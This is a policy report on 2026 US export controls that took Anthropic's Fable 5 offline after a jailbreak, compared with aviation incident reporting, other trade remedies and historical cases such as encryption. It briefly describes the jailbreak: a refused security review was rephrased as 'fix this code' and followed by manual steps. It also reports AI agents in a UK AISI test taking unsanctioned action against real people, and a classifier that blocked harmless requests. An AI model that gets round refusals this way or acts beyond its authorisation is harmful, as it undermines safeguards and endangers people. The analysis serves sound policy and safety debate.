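American aviation had the same problem in the 1970s. On December 1, 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

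The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a safety reporting program in 1975. Pilots distrusted it because the FAA could suspend their licenses, so NASA, which had no power over pilots, took over the reports in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System still works in much the same way. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report. Analysts may call for details. They then remove everything that identifies the person and add the report to a public database. If the hazard is urgent, they send an alert to the FAA or others who can fix it.

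The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, except for accidents and crimes. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and reports it within ten days can also usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation some other way.

The number of reports grew from about 400 a month in the early years to more than 8,000 a month by the late 2010s. Immunity can't explain all of that growth, because air traffic also increased and filing became easier. The effect of immunity is clearer in Denmark, which passed a law in 2001 that made reporting by air traffic controllers confidential and free of punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The increase came from controllers reporting things they had previously kept to themselves, not from a sudden rise in danger.

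There is less evidence about quality. Follow-up calls let NASA's analysts learn why a mistake happened, which radar data can't show. But people choose whether to report, so NASA warns against using the number of reports to estimate how common a hazard is. Immunity can also attract reports from people who mainly want protection. In 2009, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that poor guidance left a related program run with the airlines open to abuse as an amnesty, and that the FAA received too little of the program's data to spot national trends.

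Under a similar system for AI, Amazon's researchers could have sent the jailbreak to a neutral body, which would have tested it on other companies' models. Anthropic later found that other models could produce the same results without a jailbreak. The body might therefore have warned several developers or concluded that the finding was minor, and nobody would have had to take Fable 5 offline first.

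The aviation model would need some changes to work for AI. There are thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so removing a company's name from a report would often fail to hide its identity. Publishing a jailbreak can also help attackers, while publishing an account of a confusing runway sign carries almost no such risk. Amazon was reporting a weakness in Anthropic's product, so immunity for whoever reports a problem would not have protected Anthropic. The protection would have to cover the developer too, at least for honest mistakes that it promptly fixes.

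NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as a significant action by an AI agent that nobody instructed and that breaks its operator's limits. It also defines near misses, which aviation reporting is best at collecting. The breach at Hugging Face would count as a control incident, but the Fable 5 jailbreak wouldn't, because the definition excludes actions that an attacker instructed.

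One of the ten practices is notifying the government. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from a May workshop, distinguished formal notices to an authority from the continuous exchange of safety information among developers, researchers and governments. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed sharing incident information as future work.

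### Britain's security institute

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American center made a similar change a few months later. The British institute works with intelligence agencies and tests unreleased models, but it cannot block them.

UK AISI publishes much more about American models than CAISI does. Digital Today reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of UK AISI's hardest hacking tasks, against 68.6% for Anthropic's Mythos. GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated company break-in in two of ten attempts, but no model succeeded against a simulated industrial control system. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of tests on national security and public safety. It also includes a survey in which a third of British respondents had used AI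 for emotional support, a subject that American security testers have largely ignored.

UK AISI has also disclosed an embarrassing incident of its own. During a routine hacking test in 2026, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations".

A security focus therefore doesn't require an agency to hide its results or have power over companies. Britain's institute may be productive because of its budget, which is about eight times CAISI's, rather than its openness or lack of power. It also doesn't publish everything, and in 2024 it identified models only by color. Its weakness is that it depends on permission, which it lost for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under Lutnick's June letter.

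### How to tell whether the evidence has improved

The number of tests is a poor measure of progress, since an agency can run the same uninformative test on every model. The number of incident reports is also hard to interpret, because it can rise when people report incidents more honestly or when models become more dangerous.

A better measure would be how many of a model's serious problems the government found first. When a developer releases a model, the testers would deposit a dated, sealed list of the problems they had found. A year later, a reviewer with a security clearance, from outside the testing agency, would compare the list with every serious problem that anyone had found since. The government would then publish two figures, neither of which would reveal how to attack anything: the share of serious problems that its testers had caught before release, and the share of their warnings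 that proved correct. The second figure would prevent testers from scoring well by warning about everything.

The reviewer would need to score the developer's own testers and private groups the same way as the agency. If the NSA caught 60% of the serious problems in a model and a university team with the same access caught 65%, the agency's secret information would not have added much. If the NSA caught several serious problems that everyone else had missed, that would be strong evidence for giving it the job.

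Someone would have to define "serious" in advance, because officials and developers may disagree about it, as they did over the Fable 5 jailbreak. The government's own testers had missed a serious problem before the launch if officials were right about the danger, but very little if Anthropic was right.

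## Are trade and security remedies too blunt for AI models?

Based on the public evidence, the June 2026 letter to Anthropic was too blunt for the flaw that prompted it. But trade and security agencies can be more precise. BIS has also issued rules with numerical thresholds, long phase-in periods and clear ways to comply.

People often call a remedy blunt just because they dislike it. Four questions make the complaint easier to check:

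- How many harmless uses does the remedy stop along with the dangerous ones?
- How much notice do the affected people get?
- Is there a stated way to comply, so that a company knows how to keep or regain permission?
- Does the government treat similar products alike?

A remedy can do badly on one of these criteria and still be right. For example, if criminals were using a model to empty bank accounts, a month's notice before restricting it would mostly give them more time to steal.

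### Five remedies compared

Commerce banned sales of Kaspersky's antivirus software in June 2024 because antivirus programs have deep access to a computer, and it thought the Russian government could make Kaspersky exploit that access. Before the ban, Commerce sent the company a preliminary finding and judged the safeguards Kaspersky proposed in reply inadequate. Kaspersky then had 30 days to stop signing new customers and about 100 days to stop sending updates. Customers could legally keep the software, though antivirus software soon loses its value without updates.

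The connected vehicle rule of January 2025 gave companies far more time. It bars Chinese and Russian technology from the systems that link passenger cars to outside networks, and from automated driving software. Commerce asked for public comments twice before finishing the rule. The software ban starts with model year 2027 and the hardware ban with model year 2030. A carmaker can switch suppliers and file a declaration, ask Commerce how the rule applies, or request a special authorization. Complying is harder for a carmaker under Chinese control, because the rule restricts its sales of connected cars even if they contain no banned parts.

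Acting on a finding by security officials, the FCC put all foreign-made drones and their critical components on its Covered List in December 2025. New models could no longer get the approval they need for sale, but shops could keep selling models that already had it. At first the FCC treated a new drone from a NATO ally like one from DJI, the Chinese market leader. In January 2026 it temporarily exempted drones on a Pentagon-approved list and those with enough American content.

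Under the November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips, a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows the center will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. The threshold equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule took effect on November 19, three days after BIS filed it for public inspection, but data centers already serving such customers got 90 days to obtain a license.

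| Remedy | Harmless uses stopped | Notice | Way to comply | Like cases treated alike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Nearly all uses of two models, by everyone | None. The order took effect immediately | Individual licenses, with no published standard for getting one | No. Comparable models stayed on sale |
| Kaspersky ban, 2024 | All US sales, including to home users | 30 days for new sales, about 100 for updates | None for Kaspersky; customers could switch | Unclear. Commerce investigated one company |
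| Connected vehicle rule, 2025 | Banned parts and software, even if nobody had tampered with them | Over a year for software, about four for hardware | Several published routes | Mostly. One rule for all passenger cars, but not heavy trucks |
| Foreign drone restriction, 2025 | All new foreign models at first | None for new models; older ones unaffected | Exemptions, some added weeks later | No. Older models with similar risks stayed on sale |
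| Remote chip access rule, 2026 | Large-scale civilian computing for the listed customers, unless licensed | Three days, or 90 for existing services | Stay below the threshold or get a license | Mostly. One threshold for all data centers |

The letter did worst overall, and it was the only one of the five that took an American product away from American customers. But it did best on duration, which the table leaves out. It lasted 18 days, while the Kaspersky ban has no end date.

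### A letter or a rule

BIS or its technology supply chain office handled every remedy in the table except the drone restriction, so the choice of agency can't explain all the differences between them. Whether the agency sends a private letter or publishes a rule matters at least as much as which agency acts.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had published a rule for AI models, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. According to King & Spalding, its control on weights covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer could estimate a model's total before training began. Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025) reported that companies had 120 days to comply and that BIS would take comments for four months.

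That rule also had weaknesses, since training computation is only a rough guide to danger. The Trump administration dropped the rule after industry and allies protested. But a company could read it and object to particular parts, which Anthropic's customers couldn't do with an unpublished letter.

Exporters of certain advanced chips to China had clearer instructions than Anthropic had in June for serving a customer in Canada. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for those exports with case-by-case review. The conditions included laboratory testing of each shipment and strict customer checks to prevent unauthorized remote use.

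A published rule can still be blunt. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among countries on export controls, added limits on "intrusion software". Katie Moussouris, the security expert who read Amazon's report on Fable 5, later helped renegotiate those limits. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the wording was so broad it covered incident response and vulnerability disclosure, which defenders do every day. Experts could see the mistake because the text was public, but it took them years to win exemptions.

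The agency that issues a rule also isn't always the one that chose the tool. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the November chip rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The issuing agency's statute still matters, because export law lets BIS act by letter without giving notice or facing ordinary court review. The government therefore has little legal pressure to choose the slower, clearer method.

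### Steps short of a shutdown

Safety regulators usually have several options between doing nothing and removing a product. If a medical device is defective, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can warn doctors, have the maker correct devices where they are, or seek a recall of only the affected batches. It can also take the whole product off the market.

NHTSA, the US car safety regulator, has dealt with faulty software by having it corrected while it stayed in use. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars because Autopilot, its driver assistance system, did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla sent the fix over the internet, and owners kept driving their cars. But NHTSA had opened its investigation more than two years earlier, and in April 2024 it opened another to find out whether the fix worked. If an AI model were dangerous, a remedy this slow would do little to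 protect people in the meantime.

Safety regulators also sometimes halt all use of a product. The FAA grounded Boeing's 737 MAX for 20 months after two crashes killed 346 people. In 1977 the health secretary used an emergency power to suspend approval of phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal buildup of acid in the blood. He delayed the suspension by about 90 days so that patients could change treatment. Regulators can therefore include notice in an emergency order when a sudden stop would itself be harmful.

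*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes similar steps for AI. A narrow jailbreak would call for a patch and monitoring, while a moderate increase in users' ability to do harm might require narrower access and more logging. If users could bypass the safeguards on a highly dangerous capability, the government could temporarily restrict the model, but only an acute threat would justify an emergency order.

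Someone would still have to decide how serious a jailbreak is, which was the main disagreement in June. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily others can find or obtain it

Amazon's technique would score low on the first, since Anthropic found that weaker models could produce the same results. It would probably score low on the third too, because Moussouris describes a manual process with several steps. Anthropic has an interest in how people score jailbreaks of its models, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the framework.

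If those scores are right, the proportionate response was to patch Fable 5 while it stayed online. Officials who thought the jailbreak might lead to Mythos-level hacking could reasonably have wanted temporary limits on Fable 5.

### What the shutdown cost

Nobody has published a reliable total for the cost of the 18 days. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued, made the most dramatic claim, arguing in its complaint, as quoted by The Next Web, that competitive ground lost during a suspension "cannot be regained after the fact". That may be true in a fast-moving market, but Fable 5 had been out for only three days when Anthropic suspended it, and Legion could still use Anthropic's older models. Legion also needed to show irreparable harm to get an emergency ruling. No court appears to have tested the claim.

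FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) tried to estimate the damage to Anthropic before its initial public offering (IPO). It put the company's likely market value at about $1.1 trillion both before and after the order, but the low end of its range fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion when Commerce lifted the controls. Its estimate of the chance of an IPO by late May 2027 fell from 88% to 78%. These figures are one forecaster's judgments, not measured losses. Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, about four weeks earlier than the forecast's midpoint.

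Anthropic warned investors that the government could take action against it again. Its prospectus said that such measures could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever their outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The prospectus also said officials might apply rules selectively, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (2026). Companies list nearly every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so these warnings are weak evidence of actual losses.

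### The effect on cyber defenders

Moussouris describes what Amazon's researchers did more precisely than the government has. They asked the models for a security review of open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. When Fable 5 refused, they asked it instead to "fix this code", then worked through several manual steps to get scripts that tested the fixes. Defenders need to do exactly this, so Moussouris thinks nobody can remove the ability without making the model worse at defense.

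The open letter against the controls had 126 signatures when SC Media reported on it. The letter argued that defenders needed the best models, but also that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security startup, thought these statements contradicted each other. He has a point, because if GPT-5.5 could do similar work, defenders lost less than the letter implied. But that would also weaken the government's case, since attackers could use GPT-5.5 too.

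The strongest evidence that defenders benefit from these models comes from Mythos Preview, the earlier model. Mozilla's technology chief, Krikorian, says in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that a single Firefox release fixed 271 bugs the model had found. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 bugs in open-source projects, but developers had patched only 97. Losing a better bug finder for 18 days probably mattered less to projects with a long backlog than to a well-staffed team like Firefox's.

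Some of the disruption continued after Fable 5 returned, because Anthropic's new classifier blocked some harmless coding requests, which went to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that most organizations will never qualify for Mythos and so have to work with these restrictions. She also expects other American developers to try to avoid similar treatment by making their safeguards too sensitive. The extra blocking may not have been permanent, since Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic adjusted its safety interventions when it released Fable 5.1 in September.

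### Allies and other suppliers

The shutdown alarmed European politicians across the political spectrum. In France, the far-right leader Jordan Bardella urged support for the French developer Mistral, while the left-wing leader Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of a "digital colony" of the United States. A European Commission spokesperson said the shutdown further illustrated Europe's need for technological sovereignty. CEPA, a transatlantic relations think tank, concluded that allied governments that build on American frontier models are at Washington's mercy.

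Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, collects many of these reactions but rejects the idea that Washington aimed a "kill switch" at Europe. He argues that officials wanted the models offline for everyone, and that the order focused on foreigners because export control was the strongest tool they could use immediately. His argument is convincing, but it makes the remedy look less precise, because the order cut off a French hospital's security team and did not address an American cybercriminal.

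Rival suppliers used the order to market their own models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, report that the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and promoted it as free of borders. The Japanese developer Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". A foreign government cannot simply switch off a model once customers have downloaded its weights.

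It is harder to show that many buyers moved. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that period came before the June order, and the Chinese models were also cheaper, so the order probably strengthened an existing trend.

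Former export control chief William Reinsch writes for CSIS that strict American controls have encouraged foreign alternatives before, including for night vision equipment and high-performance computers. A buyer may accept a slightly worse product if the supply is more reliable. A shift to foreign suppliers could take years to appear, so Anthropic's quick recovery doesn't rule it out.

### The case for acting quickly

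The government's best defense of the letter is that officials can't wait for a public comment period when a live model has a flaw. A jailbreak can spread online in hours, and officials can't recall exploit code once attackers have it. Christakis notes that European authorities would also have felt pressure to act on a credible warning. Krikorian, who called the shutdown reckless, concedes that an export control can provide extra time.

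But speed helps only if officials restrict the right thing. According to a New York Times report that Christakis cites, some officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading because GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* adds that Commerce did not restrict OpenAI's Daybreak, which could find and patch flaws in a similar way. Even if the danger was real, then, attackers still had other tools.

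Supporters can also argue that the threat of controls made companies cooperate. Anthropic promised more early access and joint testing, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 when the government asked. OpenAI's decision is stronger evidence because Anthropic had already let the government test Fable 5. But David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst quoted by Fortune (2026), warned of a "chilling effect" on research if companies fear losing billions of dollars to a sudden order.

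Officials also narrowed the controls after two weeks, when Lutnick let more than 100 organizations use Mythos 5 again, so an export control doesn't have to be all or nothing. But Lutnick could probably have exempted at least some of these partners from the start. He may have needed time to check the newer overseas partners, given the suspicions about links to China. That is a weaker reason for cutting off the foreign employees of the American banks and technology companies that had been using Anthropic's restricted models since April.

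## What happened when control of encryption, satellites and nuclear power changed hands?

Changing the agency in charge usually mattered less than changing the rules it worked under. The Commerce Department kept encryption under tight control for three years after taking it over from the State Department, then lifted most of the restrictions itself. Moving satellites to the State Department cost American manufacturers some sales, but the larger estimates of the damage are probably too high. Separating nuclear regulation from nuclear promotion helped in the long run, although some of the most embarrassing secrets became public before the split.

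In all three cases the agency changed while the technology stayed much the same, so they are better evidence than most history of whether the agency matters. They are still poor experiments, because politicians tend to move a technology to a new agency after a scandal or market growth, and it's hard to separate the effects of those events from those of the move.

### Encryption as a weapon

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the Cold War, governments were its main users, and the State Department controlled encryption products as munitions, on the same list as missiles and tanks. The department relied on technical advice from the NSA, which wanted to keep reading foreign messages.

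In practice, officials mostly controlled the length of the key. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so guessing a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 (2^16) times as long as guessing a 40-bit key. From 1992, companies could get quick approval to export some products with 40-bit keys. Netscape therefore offered a strong version of its web browser in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the 40-bit version in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

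The controls also made some odd distinctions. In 1994 the State Department let an engineer, Philip Karn, export a textbook with encryption code printed in it, but decided that a disk containing the same code was a munition, even though anyone abroad who owned the book could type the code in.

In 1992, Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, asked whether he could publish an encryption program he had written. Officials told him he needed an arms export license, and he sued in 1995. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held in April 1996 that source code counts as speech. In November, President Clinton ordered that licensing of nonmilitary encryption exports move from the State Department to the Commerce Department. In December, Patel held that the State Department's licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint.

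### The move to Commerce

In the *Memorandum on Encryption Export Policy* of November 15, 1996, President Clinton transferred control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department, citing encryption's growing use to protect private data and the value of the market to American companies. Encryption designed for military use stayed on the munitions list.

The transfer did little to make the system more open. In a companion order, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, Clinton (1996) said that facts about whether comparable products were available abroad "cannot be made subject to public disclosure or judicial review" without endangering classified information. He therefore suspended the foreign availability provisions of export law for these products. An American company that lost a sale to a German rival with equally strong encryption could tell the Commerce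 Department, but the department didn't have to consider it.

The security agencies also kept their influence. Defense could review any license application, and Justice gained a vote on the committees that settled disputes. Posting encryption code on the internet counted as exporting it unless the person posting it took adequate precautions to keep it from going abroad.

The public could comment on Commerce's interim rule of December 1996, and 45 commenters did, according to *Export licensing*, a later notice from the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS). Export controls also became slightly more flexible, letting companies export 56-bit encryption products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery, a system that stores a spare key where police with legal authority can get it.

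Much of the best public evidence about encryption came from outside the agencies. A National Research Council committee, most of whose members had security clearances, concluded in 1996 that the country could debate encryption policy reasonably without classified information. In early 1998 a Justice Department official testified that breaking one message encrypted with a 56-bit key had taken 14,000 computers four months. That July the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Bernstein's lawsuit, broke one in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The NSA presumably knew such a machine was possible but had no reason to disclose it.

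### The relaxation of 2000

Bernstein's case continued after control of encryption moved to Commerce. Judge Patel ruled against Commerce's regulations in 1997, and in May 1999 two of three appeals judges agreed with her, partly because the regulations put so few limits on officials' discretion. The appeals court withdrew that opinion a few months later so that more judges could rehear the case, but the rehearing never happened because Commerce changed the regulations first. Another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech, without deciding whether the licensing rules were lawful. The litigation is therefore a weaker precedent than people often suggest, though it probably put pressure on the government.

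In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export encryption with keys of any length to nearly all private customers outside embargoed countries, after a one-time review. Programmers could post publicly available source code online if they notified the government. Commerce had also enforced the strict rules for the previous three years, so a change of agency can't explain the change of policy. Online shopping had made strong encryption a necessity, foreign companies were selling it, and a majority of House members had sponsored a bill to relax the controls.

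The old export rules caused security problems long after they ended. In March 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw called FREAK. Many web servers still accepted 512-bit RSA keys, a different type from Netscape's 40-bit keys but also weak enough to export in the 1990s. An attacker who could intercept traffic between a user and a website could trick both sides into using the weak key, then break it in several hours on rented computers for about $100. More than a third of the servers that browsers trusted were vulnerable, and so was the NSA's website. Researchers announced a related flaw, Logjam, two months later.

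Export controls were only part of the cause. Companies had left the weak option switched on for 15 years, and some browsers had a bug that made them accept a weak key they hadn't asked for. But engineers had added that option because of the export rules. Officials had meant the rules to weaken foreigners' encryption, but Americans ended up using the weak encryption too.

### Satellites go back to the State Department

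The Clinton administration also moved control of commercial communications satellite exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department in 1996. That February, a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral had crashed. Engineers from Loral and its competitor Hughes reviewed the Chinese investigation without US officials taking part. The Pentagon later concluded that the engineers had very likely led China to the true cause of the failure, and that the companies had committed a serious export violation by helping without a license.

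Members of Congress worried that the advice would improve China's missiles. Congress put all satellites and their parts back on the munitions list from March 1999 and took away the president's power to remove them. But Hoffner (2020) points out in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* that the violations mainly concerned the rocket, and that the companies' satellite licenses did not cover information about rockets. The engineers had therefore broken the rules already in place. ITAR stands for the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the State Department's rules for munitions.

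The new controls were poorly matched to the danger. When an American satellite went to Russia for launch, the law required its manufacturer to guard a special table that had held the satellite, even after workers had attached the satellite to the rocket. The law did not require anyone to monitor talks between American and Russian engineers about adapting a Russian engine for a new American rocket. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) gives both examples and finds that treating ordinary satellites as munitions provided "no noticeable benefit to national security".

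Officials denied fewer than 1% of license applications between 2003 and 2006, but they took more than three months on average to process an agreement to give a foreign customer technical help. Some companies also avoided exports they might have been free to make. One turned down a Canadian order for satellite magnets because it found the rules hard to understand, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014).

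That survey suggests that the controls also discouraged research. Among organizations that used the export system, 28% of universities had changed their research spending because of it, compared with 9% of companies. Universities often have foreign students and staff, so the deemed export rules affect them more. The rules were public, but they made it harder for engineers to share what they knew.

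### How many sales did the controls cost?

An earlier official study, the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), found that the American share of the market had fallen by every measure it used:

| American share of | Before the change | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–98) | 52% | 42% |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 79% | 65% |
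| The same, in geosynchronous orbit only | 72% (1994–98) | 66% | 62% |

In the 2007 study, companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales over four years, mainly because licenses took so long. The 2014 survey put the losses between 2009 and 2012 at $988 million to $2 billion. The Aerospace Industries Association, which lobbied to loosen the controls, estimated that manufacturers had lost $21 billion from 1999 to 2009, according to Space Daily's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components*. That is about $2 billion a year, more than three times the annual rate in the 2007 study.

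Hoffner disputes that the controls caused the decline. The American share of revenue returned to 69% in 2013, while the State Department was still in charge. The telecommunications crash of the early 2000s had bankrupted several American satellite operators, and Europe and China had their own reasons to build up space industries. A Franco-Italian manufacturer's best-selling "ITAR-free" satellite turned out to contain American parts that needed licenses.

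The timing also weakens the case against the controls. The industry counts a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, often three years or more after the order. Much of the high American share in 1996–98 therefore came from satellites ordered while the State Department was in charge, and most of the drop in 1999–2001 came from orders placed before the change. But Hoffner's 69% is also an imperfect measure, because the revenue figures include satellites for governments. The American government buys mostly American satellites, so a few expensive spy satellites could raise the share without any additional sales to foreign customers.

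The ten-point fall in geosynchronous communications satellites probably measures lost competitiveness better, because it excludes government satellites and the large American constellations of the late 1990s. Some of that fall had other causes, including too many manufacturers for the available work (Satellite Today, *Experts See Export Controls Harming U.S. Sales*, 2006).

The sales figures come from surveys of companies that wanted looser rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which stood to gain authority over satellites, ran the surveys. Its slides on the 2014 survey don't list export controls among the ten main threats to companies' long-term survival, although larger companies raised them more often. The 2012 report is more persuasive about whether the controls were worth having, because in it the State Department argued for giving up some of its own power.

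The effect was clearest in China. The Space Review reported that no Chinese operator had bought a satellite subject to American export rules since 1999, and that at least six orders had gone to European and Israeli companies. China also developed its own model and sold it to Nigeria and Venezuela. Congress had wanted to keep American technology from China, so the loss of Chinese orders was partly intended. But the Defense and State departments found that the policy also harmed security, because the government learned less about what other countries were building when they stopped buying American parts.

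### A list based on measurements

Congress gave the president back his power over satellites in early 2013, and ordinary commercial satellites returned to Commerce in November 2014. The Pentagon reviewed every item before the move. An item stayed on the munitions list if it was inherently military, or if it gave the United States a critical advantage and was available almost exclusively from American suppliers. The new list defined items as far as possible by measurable properties, such as speed and accuracy, instead of by the designer's intent. It kept 16 technologies under the stricter rules, including certain atomic clocks and high-performance star trackers, which help determine a satellite's orientation.

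Exporters also got cheaper licenses that lasted four years, and often needed no license to sell to close allies. The ban on sales to China remained. The new system was much more precise than the old one, partly because control moved to Commerce, whose rules can treat Canada differently from China more easily than the arms rules can. But Congress could have let the State Department use a shorter list at any time after 1999. Falling defense budgets and a growing commercial market also made politicians more willing to change the law in 2013.

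### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run a government monopoly on nuclear technology, mostly in secret and mostly for weapons. In 1954 it let private companies build reactors and gave the AEC two more jobs: promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock (2010) conclude in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that one agency couldn't do all three. They wrote as historians for the regulator that replaced the AEC, but the AEC's conduct supports their conclusion.

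In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an advanced reactor within 30 miles of Detroit. The AEC's panel of outside experts reported that there wasn't enough information to be sure it could run there safely. While the agency was still considering the permit, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional committee that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The AEC refused to give the panel's report to Michigan's governor, and offered it to its oversight committee in Congress only if members kept it confidential. It then approved construction three to one. One commissioner in the majority admitted that they would ordinarily want more assurance first, but said that waiting might delay an important program.

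Congress responded in 1957 by requiring the panel to publish its reports on license applications and the AEC to hold public hearings. The AEC disliked these reforms but accepted them because they were attached to an accident insurance program it wanted. Congressional staff also considered a separate safety agency but advised against it, mainly because it would be hard to find enough qualified people.

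### The accident study nobody published

In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission published a study estimating that a major reactor accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage. Time magazine later wrote that the estimate had probably turned more people against nuclear power than any other argument.

Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory updated the study in 1964 and 1965 for the larger reactors that companies were planning. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the new estimates as 45,000 deaths and $17 billion in damage. This time the AEC didn't publish the results, and it told Congress only in general terms that an accident could be worse than estimated in 1957.

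The agency had some reason to fear that the public would misread the numbers, because the researchers had calculated the consequences of a severe accident without properly estimating its likelihood. But it could have explained this when it released the numbers. The working papers became public in 1973, after a lawyer for environmental groups threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act, and showed that officials had worried about the public reaction.

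More disclosures came at public hearings on emergency cooling systems, which ran from January 1972 to July 1973. Experts from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted the calculations behind the agency's safety rules. The AEC still had all three of its jobs then, so these disclosures owed more to open hearings, the information law and persistent opponents than to any reorganization.

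### The split of 1974

President Ford signed the law that broke up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) on October 11, 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, while a new research agency, later part of the Energy Department, took over the laboratories and the weapons work. Both opened on January 19, 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). Congress was concerned about safety, but after the oil embargo of 1973 it also wanted to bring the government's scattered energy research into one agency.

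The NRC (2014) is generous to its early years when it credits the split with "ensuring credible oversight of the nuclear industry". In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators wrongly shut off emergency cooling. They recovered in time, but neither the NRC nor the manufacturer made sure that operators at other plants learned from it. A similar sequence at Three Mile Island in March 1979 melted about half of a reactor's core. A presidential commission found that the NRC was preoccupied with licensing new plants and had kept some of the AEC's promotional attitude. Many of the NRC's staff had come from the AEC, which probably helps explain this.

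The NRC was more willing than the AEC to question reassuring evidence in public. In 1975 it published a large study, begun under the AEC, that estimated a very low chance of a deadly accident. Outside reviewers found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC set up an office to look for patterns in operating problems, and it now publishes the incident reports that plants must file. The accident probably contributed as much to these changes as the agency's independence did.

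When control changed hands, remedies changed less than evidence did. In September 1974 the AEC ordered the shutdown of 21 reactors of one type so that inspectors could look for cracks in their pipes. Within two weeks of opening, the NRC issued a similar order for 23 reactors. Both agencies could target one kind of part in one kind of plant because they licensed each plant individually and knew how it was built.

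### How far the comparisons apply to AI

The encryption case fits published weights better than models that customers use over the internet. Bernstein wanted to release code that nobody could have recalled, whereas Anthropic can change or withdraw Fable 5. If the government required a weaker version for foreigners, the developer could later retire it completely, while old copies of export-grade encryption remained on other people's machines. The weaker version could still cause lasting damage, because Americans rely on open-source software that foreign programmers help to maintain, and a flaw that a weaker model misses may stay in that software for years.

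The argument over foreign availability has returned almost unchanged. Anthropic said in June 2026 that a Chinese model could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, but the administration published no analysis of its own. Clinton at least said openly in his encryption order that he would not discuss the subject.

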